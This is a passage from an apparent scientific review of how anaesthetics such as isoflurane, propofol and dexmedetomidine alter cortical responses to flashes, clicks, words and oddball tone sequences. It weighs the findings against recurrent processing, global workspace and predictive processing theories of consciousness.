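Experiments on touch support the second possibility. In awake rats, the late response of somatosensory neurons has large receptive fields and weakens when stimuli come more than twice a second. Cooling a part of the thalamus outside the main sensory relays abolished late responses. Chapin, Waterhouse and Woodward, who recorded from somatosensory neurons in awake and halothane-anaesthetised rats in 1981, attributed the late response to a route through the reticular formation and this part of the thalamus. That route requires no feedback from higher cortical areas. It resembles the one proposed for the secondary discharge in Forbes's cats, which also failed when shocks came too quickly.

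Another explanation is that late activity has crossed more synapses. Suppose an anaesthetic lets each synapse pass 90% of its usual signal. After three synapses, 73% of the signal remains (0.9³), and after ten, only 35% does. Late responses would then weaken most even if the drug affected every connection equally. If so, we couldn't infer from the loss of late activity whether the signal had travelled forwards, backwards or around a local circuit, only that it had taken a longer path.

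A stimulus that stays on can also produce late activity, because it keeps driving signals forwards through the visual system. The team cites recordings from monkey V1 under isoflurane and nitrous oxide in which responses lasted up to 300 ms, and suggests that the continuing stimulus sustained them. A 2 ms flash provides much less continuing input, so late spikes after it are more likely to come from activity within the brain, though that activity need not be feedback from a higher area.

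Feedback can also arrive early. Signals take only a few milliseconds to travel between neighbouring visual areas, so a signal can leave V1 and return well within 100 ms. The early response that desflurane spared may therefore include some feedback, so the early and late windows are not reliable measures of feedforward and feedback activity respectively.

### Tones and flashes in the same piece of cortex

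Raz, Grady and colleagues (2014), in *Preferential effect of isoflurane on top-down vs. bottom-up pathways in sensory cortex*, separated top-down from bottom-up input by anatomy rather than by timing. They implanted electrodes through the layers of auditory cortex in ten rats and presented tones and flashes. Sound reaches this area mainly through the auditory thalamus, whose fibres end in the middle layers. Visual signals arrive less directly, from higher visual cortex and less specific parts of the thalamus, through fibres that end mainly in the upper and lower layers. Consistent with this anatomy, a tone produced a response in the middle layers at about 12 ms, while a flash produced one after about 50 ms that was largest in the deep layers. The team used the response to flashes as a proxy for top-down input.

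The researchers measured response size from the electrical current flowing into neurons at each depth. The table gives the median response size under isoflurane as a multiple of the size without the drug.

| Isoflurane | State of the rats | Response to tones | Response to flashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Active, righting reflex intact | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| 0.8–0.9% | Righting reflex just lost | 1.84 | 0.01 |
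| 1.6% | Deep anaesthesia | 1.91 | 6.09 |

At the concentration just high enough to abolish the righting reflex, the response to tones nearly doubled, while the response to flashes almost disappeared. A general loss of excitability cannot explain this difference, because both responses came from the same piece of cortex under the same drug.

Part of the effect arises within the cortex. In slices of mouse brain, the team electrically stimulated either the fibres from the auditory thalamus or the fibres from other cortical areas. At 1% isoflurane, the response to the thalamic fibres fell to 74% of its original size and the response to the cortical fibres fell to 38%. At 2%, they fell to 36% and 9%. These short-latency responses had probably crossed a single synapse, so the number of synapses cannot explain the difference. The team suspects that the response to the cortical fibres shrinks more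 because those fibres end further from the cell body. Researchers later pursued this idea in work on dendrites in mice.

This is the best evidence so far that an anaesthetic selectively weakens top-down signals. It is much weaker evidence that losing those signals causes unconsciousness, because the response to flashes had already collapsed at 0.4%, a dose at which the rats were moving about and responsive. If experience requires this kind of top-down input, those rats should have been unconscious. Raz and colleagues reply that they did not test behaviour in detail at that dose, and that the rats' awareness may already have declined.

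A better reply for a defender of recurrent processing theory is that the theory concerns exchange among visual areas, while Raz's group measured a visual influence on hearing. A rat could lose that influence and still see and hear normally. But this reply also limits how much the experiment can support the theory, because if the pathway is irrelevant when it fails in an active rat, it is also irrelevant when it fails in an unconscious one.

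At 1.6%, the response to flashes returned at six times its normal size. The flashes triggered late bursts like those the Hudetz group had seen in visual cortex. A researcher who treated late activity as a measure of feedback would have concluded that feedback was far stronger in deeply anaesthetised rats than in awake ones.

### Gamma under propofol and isoflurane

If a change in the cortex explains unconsciousness in general, it should occur under every drug that causes unconsciousness. In *Coherence of Visual-Evoked Gamma Oscillations Is Disrupted by Propofol* (2019), Aggarwal, Brennan and colleagues compared isoflurane and propofol in the same seven mice. They used spontaneous activity to choose doses of equal potency, so that the lower dose of each drug produced slow waves and the higher dose produced burst suppression. At each dose, they presented 100 flashes and recorded from the surface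 of the visual cortex.

The averaged response was smaller and shorter under propofol than under isoflurane, but the team found no difference in size between the drugs on single trials. The responses were less consistent from trial to trial under propofol, so they partly cancelled out in the average. The average correlation between trials was 0.21 under isoflurane and 0.06 under propofol.

The most consistent part of the response under isoflurane was a gamma oscillation near 40 cycles a second. To measure its consistency, the team took the phase φ of the oscillation on each trial, which is its position in the cycle at a given moment, and computed

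ITPC = |(1/N) Σ exp(iφₖ)|

where N is the number of trials. This inter-trial phase coherence equals 1 if the oscillation is at the same point of its cycle on every trial. With random phases and 100 trials, it is typically about 0.1. Coherence was higher under isoflurane than under propofol in six of the seven mice, with the largest difference at 80 to 130 ms. Four mice received isoflurane again after the propofol had cleared, and their coherence rose again, though not completely. The order of the drugs is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

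Both drugs can make a mouse unconscious, but only propofol greatly disrupted the timing of gamma. So a mouse can be unconscious without that disruption, which means that well-timed gamma in visual cortex does not guarantee experience. The experiment had no waking condition, so the timing was "preserved" only relative to propofol. The team also did not test consciousness directly, and one mouse moved spontaneously at the standard low dose of propofol and needed more.

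Recurrent processing theory can accommodate this only if it specifies what counts as recurrence. Gamma rhythms arise largely from local loops, in which excitatory neurons drive inhibitory ones that then briefly silence them. Under isoflurane, those loops still responded to a flash in a regular way. Recurrence within one area therefore cannot be enough for experience, and the theory has to require an exchange between areas. Aggarwal and colleagues cite work in ferrets that fits this version. A visual stimulus increased phase coherence in both V1 and prefrontal cortex when the animals were awake, but only in V1 under isoflurane and xylazine, a sedative. Recordings in people under propofol likewise suggest that responses fail to reach association cortex.

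### Context that survives anaesthesia

Exchange between visual areas in an unconscious animal would count against the bold version of the theory, and several experiments may have found such exchange. In 1999 Nothdurft, Gallant and Van Essen recorded from 146 V1 cells in anaesthetised macaques and compared the response to a single line with the response to the same line surrounded by others. The surrounding lines changed the response even though they lay outside the receptive field.

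More recent experiments used high-density probes to record from hundreds of V1 neurons in two anaesthetised macaques. The monkeys viewed large squares placed so that one edge crossed the neurons' receptive fields. About a fifth of 621 neurons responded differently to the same edge depending on which side of it the square lay. The only cues to the square's side were several degrees away, far outside the receptive field. The proportion of such neurons was similar in awake monkeys.

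These signals are similar to the figure signal that disappeared under anaesthesia in the 1998 study, since they also carry information about objects that extend beyond a neuron's own small region. Whether they count against the theory depends on how they reach V1. If they come from higher areas, some feedback survives anaesthesia, and feedback is not sufficient for experience unless the monkeys were consciously seeing the squares. If they travel along connections within V1, the theory's defenders can treat them as further local processing. The recordings do not show which route the signals take, and both may contribute.

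The drug and the visual area may also matter. *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* reports weak figure signals, starting at about 79 ms, in V4, a visual area beyond V1. The monkeys had received fentanyl, an opioid that relieves pain without removing consciousness, so the result is not evidence that figure signals occur without consciousness. The study suggests that V4 may compute the figure signal and that isoflurane, in the 1998 experiment, stopped it from getting back to V1.

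If a person looks at one image with the left eye and a different image then flashes up in front of the right, the first image disappears from view. In *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014) found that this kind of flash slightly reduced the firing of some V1 neurons that preferred the first image, in both awake and anaesthetised macaques. At least part of the reduction must therefore come from automatic competition between the eyes' signals, which continues whether or not the animal sees anything, so the reduction is not purely a correlate of conscious sight.

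Bassler, Emming and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex*, obtained a similar result in mice, with one difference. They showed a striped pattern to one eye and a flashing patchwork to the other. The patchwork weakened the average response to the stripes only slightly in awake mice but strongly under isoflurane and xylazine. It enhanced the response of 13% of neurons in awake mice, but of only one of 127 neurons under anaesthesia. In a second experiment, the stripes stayed on for six seconds and the patchwork appeared for the middle two. When the patchwork disappeared, the response to the stripes recovered in awake mice but not in anaesthetised ones.

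The anaesthetised cortex could register the conflict but could not return to its earlier response. Feedback may have failed, or local circuits may have failed to recover from inhibition. Raz and colleagues propose testing such questions more directly by silencing the descending pathways in an awake animal to see whether it loses awareness, and activating them in an anaesthetised one to see whether awareness returns.

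## Clicks and words as patients lose responsiveness under propofol

Rats and monkeys cannot report when they stop perceiving a flash, so researchers in the visual experiments had to infer unconsciousness from a reflex or the drug dose. People can follow instructions until the drug makes them unresponsive, so several research groups have played sounds to patients and volunteers while an anaesthetist slowly raised or lowered the dose.

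### Scalp responses that fade with the drug

The earliest studies recorded from the scalp, and their results seem to contradict the claim that cortical responses survive anaesthesia. Between about 10 and 80 ms after a click, the thalamus and auditory cortex produce a series of small waves (Na, Pa, Nb and Pb, with N for negative and P for positive) called the mid-latency response. Many anaesthetics make these waves smaller and later. Madler and Pöppel (1987), in *Auditory evoked potentials indicate the loss of neuronal oscillations during general anaesthesia*, interpreted this change as the loss of a rhythm. Schwender and colleagues (1997), in *Central Anesthetic Effects and Suppression of Auditory Information-Processing During General Anesthesia*, concluded that anaesthetics block sound processing at the primary auditory cortex, more completely at higher doses.

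Because some patients become aware during heart surgery, Schwender and colleagues (1994), in *Midlatency Auditory-Evoked Potentials and Explicit and Implicit Memory in Patients Undergoing Cardiac Surgery*, studied what patients retained from a taped message played during the operation. None consciously remembered the message, but some showed implicit memory of it, which means it influenced their later answers although they did not recall hearing it. This happened in more than half of the patients whose mid-latency waves survived and in none of those whose waves disappeared. The surviving waves therefore accompanied some lasting processing of speech, but they did not guarantee a conscious memory of it.

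A related measure is the 40 Hz steady-state response, which is evoked by clicks repeated 40 times a second. The clicks are 25 ms apart, close to the spacing of the mid-latency waves, so successive responses reinforce one another and produce a steady 40 Hz wave. Overlap between responses does not fully explain the wave, because neurons also adapt to the repetition.

Auditory activity near 40 Hz can track responsiveness very well. *Auditory Evoked Potentials Across Cognitive States* describes an experiment with desflurane and propofol in 22 volunteers. This activity predicted whether a person would respond, with a prediction probability of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the delay of the Nb wave, the figures were 0.86 and 0.88. Companies built monitors on such measures, with mixed success. One early model gave ten awake, unmedicated volunteers scores from 15 to 99, and 11.4%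 of the scores were low enough to suggest surgical anaesthesia. The monitor had failed to reject recordings contaminated by other signals.

How well these measures predict responsiveness also depends on the drug. *The midlatency auditory evoked potentials predict responsiveness to verbal commands* (2001) reports on 60 patients waking from xenon, isoflurane, sevoflurane or nitrous oxide. The mid-latency response predicted when patients would respond to a command under the first three gases but not under nitrous oxide, which hardly changes the waves even at concentrations that stop people responding.

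Ketamine increases the 40 Hz auditory steady-state response, whereas propofol reduces it. Plourde, Baribeau and Bonhomme (1997), in *Ketamine increases the amplitude of the 40-Hz auditory steady-state response in humans*, gave 12 patients 1.5 mg of ketamine per kilogram. Ten stopped responding to commands, five of them only briefly, and the other two kept responding. The 40 Hz response grew and did not differ consistently between responsive and unresponsive patients, so a person can have a strong 40 Hz response while unresponsive.

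### Recordings from inside the brain

In *Anesthesia-induced loss of consciousness disrupts auditory responses beyond primary cortex*, Krom, Marmelshtein and colleagues (2020) studied eight people with epilepsy in nine sessions. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the patients' brains to find the source of their seizures and were about to remove the electrodes under anaesthesia. These electrodes could show where in the cortex a response failed, which scalp electrodes cannot do.

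An anaesthetist increased the propofol in steps over 20 to 40 minutes while the patients heard half-second trains of 21 clicks, at 40 clicks a second. In seven sessions they also heard words. The patients pressed a button whenever they recognised a target word, and the team placed the loss of responsiveness midway between the last correct press and the next miss. In three sessions without usable button data, the team instead noted when the patient stopped reacting purposefully. The team then compared the first eight minutes after loss of responsiveness with eight minutes before any propofol.

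Hearing suits this comparison better than sight or touch because patients receive much the same sound whether they are awake or anaesthetised. Vision depends on eye movements, which anaesthesia stops, so a change in the visual response may reflect the still eyes instead of the loss of consciousness.

The team measured the consistency of the 40 Hz response with inter-trial phase coherence, the measure from 0 to 1 that Aggarwal's group used in mice. Each trial can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of its phase. If the phases on four trials are 0°, 0°, 90° and 90°, two arrows point right and two point up. Their average reaches 0.5 to the right and 0.5 upwards, and its length is the coherence, √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. Four phases spread evenly around the cycle would give 0.

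Before the propofol, 66% of the 612 ordinary contacts responded to the clicks. They lay in every lobe of the cortex, and the median coherence across all contacts was 0.40. After the patients stopped responding, only 22% of contacts still responded and the median coherence was 0.17, which is no better than chance for a typical contact. Of the contacts that still responded, 95% were in the temporal lobe, which contains the auditory cortex. (The temporal lobe held 60% of all contacts to begin with.)

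The result was very different at the inner end of Heschl's gyrus, where median coherence was still 0.73 after the patients stopped responding. The team treated this area as primary auditory cortex because its responses began within 30 ms. They recorded local field potentials there with microwires 0.04 mm thick, which extend from the tip of the electrode.

The 40 Hz response in association cortex became smaller under propofol. Krom and colleagues measured its power on each trial, which does not depend on alignment between trials. Power fell by about 92% at the typical responding contact outside primary cortex, and by about 39% in primary cortex. The fall in coherence from 0.40 to 0.17 is weaker evidence that the response shrank, because irregular timing alone could explain nearly all of it. By the formula given earlier, a standard deviation of 5 ms in the delay reduces the average of a 40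 Hz wave to 45% of its height, which would take coherence from 0.40 to 0.18.

The type of electrode could explain some of the difference. The team measured each ordinary contact against an electrode on the scalp, but nearly all the microwires against a neighbouring wire, so the microwires were sensitive to a much smaller region. Even the ordinary contacts closest to primary cortex fell from 0.83 to 0.37, so it is safer to compare microwires with other microwires. In one session, a set of microwires lay in the middle of Heschl's gyrus, where responses began at 52 ms instead of 17 ms. Their median coherence fell from 0.84 to 0.15. In another session, wires in two other auditory areas picked up only weak responses in the awake patient (0.25), which became slightly stronger under propofol (0.36). So not all responses just outside primary cortex failed, although the strongest did.

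These recordings explain much of the apparent conflict with the scalp studies. Primary auditory cortex is small and lies deep in a fold, so it contributes little to a scalp recording. Krom and colleagues argue that the 40 Hz response fades from the scalp because it fades in the much larger association cortex. This explanation works less well for the first mid-latency waves, because the positive wave at about 28 ms comes from the region where the microwires still recorded a strong response. The deeper anaesthesia in many surgical studies may account for the discrepancy. Slight irregularities in timing may also contribute, since they affect such brief waves most.

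### Spikes and gamma power

Local field potentials mostly reflect the input to neurons, so they don't show whether neurons in primary auditory cortex fired in response to the sounds. Krom's team therefore examined the spikes that words evoked. In primary cortex, they identified 59 distinct responses in 20 units, each a single neuron or a small group of neurons whose spikes they could not separate. Under propofol, 70% of the responses did not change significantly, 20% became stronger and 10% became weaker. Of the 55 responses they identified in nine units in the middle of Heschl's gyrus, 71% became weaker and none became stronger.

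Primary auditory cortex was therefore still sending signals as well as receiving them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that anaesthetics make people unresponsive by blocking sound at primary cortex, at least for light propofol anaesthesia. But the sample is small, and all the spike responses from the middle of Heschl's gyrus came from one set of wires in one session. Responses can also lose information without a change in overall firing rate, and Krom and colleagues acknowledge that propofol may have altered the precise timing of spikes or the way neurons combine sounds over longer periods.

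Gamma power and spiking changed differently under propofol. Researchers often use gamma power (40 to 200 Hz) to estimate how much neurons are firing, because the two usually rise and fall together. After a word, the median peak in gamma power at the ordinary contacts that responded was 0.76 decibels above background (about 19%) in awake patients and 1.53 decibels (about 42%) under propofol. The frequency of the peak dropped from 80 to 50 Hz. At the microwires, the peak rose from 1.34 to 1.62 decibels, which did not match the changes in firing on the same wires.

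Gamma power and spiking may change differently because they reflect different cells. Gamma rhythms depend heavily on inhibitory neurons, while electrodes outside the cells mostly detect spikes from excitatory neurons. Whatever the reason, an increase in gamma power under anaesthesia is poor evidence that the cortex is firing more. The increase fits the earlier finding in rats that volatile anaesthetics can strengthen the gamma oscillations evoked by a flash.

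### From auditory to frontal cortex in monkeys

The human spike responses came only from auditory areas. In *Propofol-mediated Unconsciousness Disrupts Progression of Sensory Signals through the Cortical Hierarchy*, Tauber, Brincat and colleagues (2024) also recorded responses to sounds beyond these areas, in two macaques. Each monkey had four grids of 64 electrodes, one in the superior temporal gyrus (a secondary auditory area), one in posterior parietal cortex and two in prefrontal cortex. In 21 sessions, the monkeys heard two different tones and felt puffs of air on the face, first awake and then during a steady infusion of propofol. The team judged that a monkey had lost consciousness when its eyes closed and stayed closed despite the puffs.

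To measure information directly, the team trained a computer program to identify the stimulus from the field potentials. The program learned from 90% of the trials in a session, then labelled the remaining 10% as one tone, the other tone or a puff. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. In awake monkeys, the program did better than chance in all four areas. Under propofol, its accuracy fell modestly in auditory cortex, much further in parietal cortex and one prefrontal area, and almost to chance in the other prefrontal area.

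The program could barely tell a tone from a puff of air using activity in these monkeys' prefrontal cortex. This is better evidence for a failure of transmission than a smaller wave would be, because a weaker response can carry as much information as a stronger one, or more, as the barbiturate experiments on touch showed. A more flexible program might have found information that this one missed, but anyone making that objection would have to explain why the same method still worked in auditory cortex.

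Propofol produces silent down states, but responses are also weakened or lost when a stimulus arrives in the up states between them. Tauber and colleagues found this using a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that uses the spikes to estimate which state the neurons are in at each moment. In auditory cortex, a stimulus that arrived in an up state evoked a response similar to the waking one, but weaker. In parietal cortex and the first prefrontal area, it evoked little or nothing, and in the second prefrontal area it evoked no spiking response. The cortex therefore does not return to normal waking activity during up states. Most of these spike results come from one monkey, because the other provided too few neurons or up states that were too short.

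Stimuli also synchronised the rhythms of different areas in awake monkeys, and this synchrony disappeared under propofol. Such synchrony may not be necessary for hearing a sound, because one of the two tones produced no detectable synchrony even in awake monkeys, which presumably heard it. This tone also produced no spiking response in the parietal cortex of the monkey whose data the team could use. It never preceded a puff of air, while the other tone always came half a second before one. Some of the activity beyond auditory cortex may therefore have reflected the importance of a sound and not whether the monkey heard it.

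The monkey and human results also differ in where the response was lost. Responses survived in a secondary auditory area of the monkeys but fell to the level of noise in the middle of Heschl's gyrus in one human session. Krom and colleagues suggest that small losses at each stage might accumulate until the response disappears. Tauber's team instead found a large drop between auditory cortex and the parietal and frontal areas, although the response could have declined gradually across areas between them that had no electrodes.

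Brain imaging in people broadly supports the view that processing fails at later stages. *GABAA Receptor in the Thalamic Specific Relay System* describes a verbal memory task in which responses persisted in primary auditory cortex during deep propofol sedation but disappeared in parts of the frontal lobe. However, it also cites a study in which both primary auditory cortex and auditory association areas kept responding to complex sounds during anaesthesia. Its own experiments on rats showed that propofol suppresses primary somatosensory cortex partly by acting on the thalamic relay for touch. Propofol can therefore impair early stages too, depending on the sense, the species and the dose.

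With these qualifications, the human and monkey recordings support the view that propofol disrupts hearing mainly by stopping signals from spreading beyond auditory cortex. This would fit global workspace theory, according to which a sound becomes conscious when the cortex broadcasts it widely.

### Large responses just before waking

Lewis, Piantoni and colleagues (2018), in *A transient cortical state with sleep-like sensory responses precedes emergence*, found an exception to this account. They played sounds to 12 people with epilepsy as propofol wore off after surgery. In the last few minutes before the patients first moved, some sounds evoked very large slow waves. The team counted only waves larger than 400 µV that lasted more than 400 ms. On the most active electrode in each patient, the median height was 550 µV. The averaged response peaked about a second after the sound began, much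 later than an ordinary auditory response.

These waves extended far beyond auditory cortex. On the surface of the brain, they appeared at 39% of frontal electrodes, 36% of temporal electrodes and 11% of parietal electrodes. Some deep electrodes in the hippocampus also recorded them. Epilepsy is unlikely to be the cause, because Lewis and colleagues also detected the waves in scalp recordings from four of ten healthy volunteers.

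The waves resemble K-complexes, the large slow waves that a sound can evoke in light sleep. In three patients also recorded during sleep, the electrodes with the largest K-complexes tended also to have the largest waves before waking. Cortical neurons seem to fall silent during both. During the waves before waking, power between 40 and 100 Hz dropped by 1.29 decibels, or about a quarter. The team did not record spikes directly, and the propofol results above show that power in this range can be a misleading measure of spiking, so the silence is likely but not certain.

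So a sound can have a large effect on the frontal cortex of an unresponsive patient. The propagation account can accommodate this if only detailed information about the sound fails to spread, rather than all of its effects. A silence that follows many different sounds carries little information about any of them. The signal that triggers it also need not pass through auditory cortex, since the thalamus could trigger the silence in several areas. In this respect it resembles the secondary discharge in Forbes's cats.

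The response still depended somewhat on the type of sound. In the volunteers, words and the person's own name evoked the waves, while clicks did not. Clicks made up 80% of the sounds they heard, so the rarity of the words and names may have mattered more than their meaning. The patients heard the different kinds of sound in more equal numbers, and in them words, clicks and other sounds evoked the waves about equally often.

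### Light sedation, responsiveness and the drug

The patients in Krom's study had a median bispectral index of 67 after they stopped responding, which is above the usual range for surgery. The American Society of Anesthesiologists would call their state deep sedation. Using a light dose helped avoid many effects of deep anaesthesia that are unrelated to losing consciousness, such as changes in circulation, but it also made it less certain that the patients were unconscious. The team points out that slow waves and rhythms near 10 Hz increased over the frontal lobe, as others have reported when propofol removes consciousness. In four sessions, clinicians also applied a painful stimulus, and the patients either did not move or moved only reflexively. However, these tests took place after the eight minutes of recording, when the patients may have been more deeply anaesthetised.

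Krom and colleagues judged that patients had lost consciousness when they stopped responding, but a patient could have gone on hearing the words without pressing the button. The recorded moment of loss also depends on the test. In *Electroencephalogram signatures of loss and recovery of consciousness from propofol*, volunteers stopped responding to clicks before they stopped responding to words, and on waking they responded to words first. If Krom and colleagues had asked their patients to respond to clicks, they would probably have put the loss of consciousness earlier.

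Attention may also explain some of the loss in association cortex. Most of the awake patients were listening for a target word, and the unresponsive ones presumably were not. Attention can strengthen cortical responses to sound, so responses might weaken in any patient who stopped doing the task. Attention is unlikely to explain the whole loss, though, because patients in the first two sessions had no such task and the team found the loss highly reproducible from session to session.

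The effect of the drug is harder to separate from the loss of consciousness. Krom's team compared patients who had received no propofol with patients whose brains contained an estimated 1.39 µg per millilitre. Any effect of propofol on association cortex would appear in this comparison, even if it didn't affect experience. The experiment by Tauber's team has the same limitation, and the team cites work in which responses in rats' auditory cortex changed before their behaviour did. A better test would keep the drug constant while the person's state changed.

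In *Physostigmine reverses propofol-induced unconsciousness and attenuation of the auditory steady state response*, Meuret, Backman and colleagues (2000) gave 17 volunteers propofol until they stopped responding and moving, and the 40 Hz response fell from 0.32 to 0.10 µV. While the infusion continued, the team gave 11 of them physostigmine, which increases the action of the transmitter acetylcholine. Nine of the 11 regained consciousness, and the 40 Hz response rose to 0.38 µV. The team also gave six volunteers scopolamine, which blocks one class of acetylcholine receptor. None of them woke, and their 40 Hz response stayed low.

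Propofol therefore does not inevitably abolish the 40 Hz response. The response disappeared when the volunteers became unresponsive and returned when they became responsive again, while the drug was still present. But physostigmine could have woken the volunteers and strengthened the response through separate actions. Scopolamine does not resolve this, because it would have blocked both. The result fits one mechanism that Krom and colleagues consider, in which association cortex stops responding because it lacks the acetylcholine and other chemical signals that keep it aroused. They also suggest that propofol may disrupt parts of the thalamus that relay signals between cortical areas.

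Lewis and colleagues provide a second reason to doubt that dose alone determines the response. They recorded eight of their patients both losing and regaining responsiveness. The patients passed through the same propofol concentrations in both directions, but the large waves appeared only during emergence from anaesthesia.

The ketamine results remain the hardest to explain. If the 40 Hz response on the scalp comes mainly from association cortex, as Krom's team argues, then Plourde's patients had strong responses beyond primary cortex while they did not respond to commands, so patients can become unresponsive without losing those responses. Plourde and colleagues thought the response might instead arise in primary auditory cortex. In that case the ketamine result is not evidence about whether signals spread, but it is harder to explain why propofol removes the scalp response while primary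 cortex keeps responding. The source of the scalp response may also differ between the two drugs. Recordings from inside the brain under ketamine, with the same clicks, could distinguish these possibilities.

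## Tones that break a pattern

Researchers use oddballs, which are rare stimuli in a series of identical ones, to test whether the cortex's response to a sound depends on the sounds before it. A click on its own can show only whether the cortex responds. In 2009 Bekinschtein and colleagues introduced a more elaborate oddball test, called the local/global test. It separates responses to a sound that differs from the last few sounds and responses to a break in a rule that listeners learn over many trials.

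Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2021), in *Arousal State-Dependence of Interactions Between Short- and Long-Term Auditory Novelty Responses*, used two spoken vowels, here called A and B, in sequences of five. Each vowel lasted 100 ms, and a new sequence began every 1.5 seconds. The first four vowels in a sequence were identical, and the fifth either repeated them (AAAAA) or differed (AAAAB). In one run, most patients heard AAAAA ten times and then a random mixture of 72 AAAAA and 18 AAAAB sequences. In another run, AAAAB was the common sequence and AAAAA the rare one. Two further runs swapped the vowels.

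The last sound is a local deviant if it differs from the four before it. It is a global deviant if it completes one of the rare sequences in that run. One sound can be either, both or neither:

| Common sequence in the run | Sequence played | Local deviant? | Global deviant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAAA | AAAAA | No | No |
| AAAAA | AAAAB | Yes | Yes |
| AAAAB | AAAAB | Yes | No |
| AAAAB | AAAAA | No | Yes |

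The local effect is the difference between the responses to local deviants and to other last sounds. The global effect is the same difference for global deviants. In scalp recordings, the local effect appears as a wave called the mismatch negativity, and the global effect as a later wave called the P3b.

### What adaptation can explain

Neurons that respond to A tend to fire less each time it repeats, a change called adaptation. Suppose each repetition reduces the response to 80% of the one before. The fifth A then evokes 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the response to the first. If B plays instead, it mostly excites neurons that have not adapted, so it evokes a nearly full response. Adaptation could therefore produce a large local effect without any expectation about the next sound.

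It cannot explain why AAAAA would evoke a larger response when it is rare. The fifth A follows four others whether the sequence is rare or common, so it should evoke the same 41%. Any extra response must depend on some record of the earlier sequences.

The rest of the global comparison is harder to interpret because the time between Bs also changes. A B comes about every 7.5 seconds on average (1.5/0.2) when AAAAB is rare, but about every 1.9 seconds (1.5/0.8) when it is common. Neurons that adapt slowly could respond more to the rarer B for that reason alone. The most convincing global effect is therefore a response to an unexpected repetition, AAAAA among many AAAABs.

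### Predictive processing and the global workspace

According to the predictive processing account, higher cortical areas use past input to predict what comes next. They send these predictions back to sensory areas, which respond less to input that matches them. Input that does not match produces an error signal, which travels forward to the higher areas and updates their predictions.

The local/global test involves predictions over two timescales. A system that tracks only the last few sounds would predict another A after AAAA in every run. A system that also tracks whole sequences would learn that the last sound is an A 80% of the time in one run and 20% in the other. A common measure of surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the event. By this measure, a final A carries 0.3 bits of surprise in the first run and 2.3 bits in the second.

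This is mainly a theory of how the brain processes input, although Nourski's group regards the continual comparison of predictions with input as a fundamental feature of conscious perception. An error signal alone is probably not enough for experience. *Automatic Sensory Predictions* (Tivadar, Knight and Tzovara, 2021) reviews work on sleep, anaesthesia and coma and reports that auditory error signals occur in various states of consciousness.

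Global workspace theory holds that many parts of the brain process information at the same time without making it conscious. A piece of information becomes conscious when neurons with long-distance connections make it available to a broad network of cortical areas, so that a person can remember it, report it and act on it. *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* (Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the theory in which the brainstem and thalamus coordinate this exchange.

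Supporters of global workspace theory expect auditory cortex to detect a local deviant without the workspace. They treat the global effect as a marker of conscious access, because a listener has to compare the sequence with a rule learned over the past minute or more. Predictive processing also implies that anaesthesia should weaken the global effect if it disrupts the feedback that carries predictions. We therefore could not use the loss of the effect to decide between the two theories.

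### Propofol and the two effects

Nourski's group tested people with epilepsy in the operating room, shortly before surgeons removed the electrodes implanted in their brains. The patients tried to press a button whenever they heard a rare sequence. After an 11-minute block without propofol, an anaesthetist started the drug and gradually raised the dose. The group classed patients as sedated while they still responded to a loud or repeated command, and as unresponsive once they needed at least mild prodding or shaking. Some "unresponsive" patients may therefore still have reacted to touch.

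Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2018), in *Auditory Predictive Coding across Awareness States under Anesthesia*, reported on six patients. While the patients were awake, the local and global effects both appeared in every region recorded, from primary auditory cortex to prefrontal cortex. Sedation greatly reduced the global effect everywhere but removed the local effect only in prefrontal cortex. When the patients became unresponsive, the global effect disappeared and the local effect remained only in auditory cortex.

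The 2021 paper analysed seven patients, and its cohort overlaps with the earlier one, so it isn't an independent replication. It asked whether the two kinds of surprise interact:

interaction = (rare AAAAB − rare AAAAA) − (common AAAAB − common AAAAA)

Each term is the power between 70 and 150 Hz after the last vowel, which the group used to estimate local firing. A positive interaction means that a change of vowel adds more to the response when the sequence is rare. Awake patients showed positive interactions at about 46% of sites in primary auditory cortex. They also tended to react faster when a rare sequence ended in a changed vowel (median 420 ms) than when it ended in a repeated one (516 ms).

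Propofol reduced the interactions, and very few remained once the patients were unresponsive. The longer pattern had probably lost some of its influence on auditory cortex, even though the cortex still responded to a change of vowel. Slow adaptation to B could also produce a positive interaction, but it is a doubtful explanation for one that nearly vanishes while the ordinary local effect survives in the same region.

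### Dexmedetomidine and sleep

Propofol's effect on the test might have been specific to drugs that act on GABA-A receptors. In *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep*, Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in seven patients under dexmedetomidine, which acts mainly on a different target, and in five patients during daytime sleep. One patient took part in both, for a total of 11 people. None of the dexmedetomidine patients had been in the 2021 propofol analysis.

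The table gives the number of recording sites with a significant effect in the averaged evoked potential under dexmedetomidine. The three figures in each cell are for awake, sedated and unresponsive patients.

| Region | Sites | Local effect | Global effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory cortex | 131 | 89, 68, 55 | 33, 9, 0 |
| Nearby temporal and parietal areas | 196 | 49, 20, 3 | 30, 10, 0 |
| Prefrontal cortex | 190 | 52, 24, 3 | 68, 23, 0 |
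| Sensorimotor cortex and posterior insula | 127 | 52, 36, 23 | 29, 10, 0 |

The main propofol result holds for this drug too. The global effect fell sharply under sedation and disappeared when the patients became unresponsive, while the local effect persisted in much of auditory cortex. At hippocampal sites the local effect disappeared too, although single neurons there have since shown oddball responses under anaesthesia.

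The site counts also complicate the group's proposal that losing the local effect beyond auditory cortex marks the loss of consciousness. In prefrontal cortex and the areas near auditory cortex, more than half of the local effects had already disappeared under sedation, while patients still responded to commands. In sensorimotor cortex and the posterior insula, nearly half remained in unresponsive patients. A count of significant sites can exaggerate how abruptly a response disappears, because a response that weakens only slightly may fall below the significance threshold.

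Sleep fits the proposal less well. As the patients went from awake to asleep, the number of sites with a local effect fell from 94 to 47 in auditory cortex and from 52 to 23 in the nearby temporal and parietal areas. Both fell by about half, so the effect did not become confined to auditory cortex as it did under dexmedetomidine. However, the criterion for sleep was looser than the criterion for unresponsiveness, and one sleeper had brief arousals. People also wake more easily from a nap than from the high doses of dexmedetomidine used in this study.

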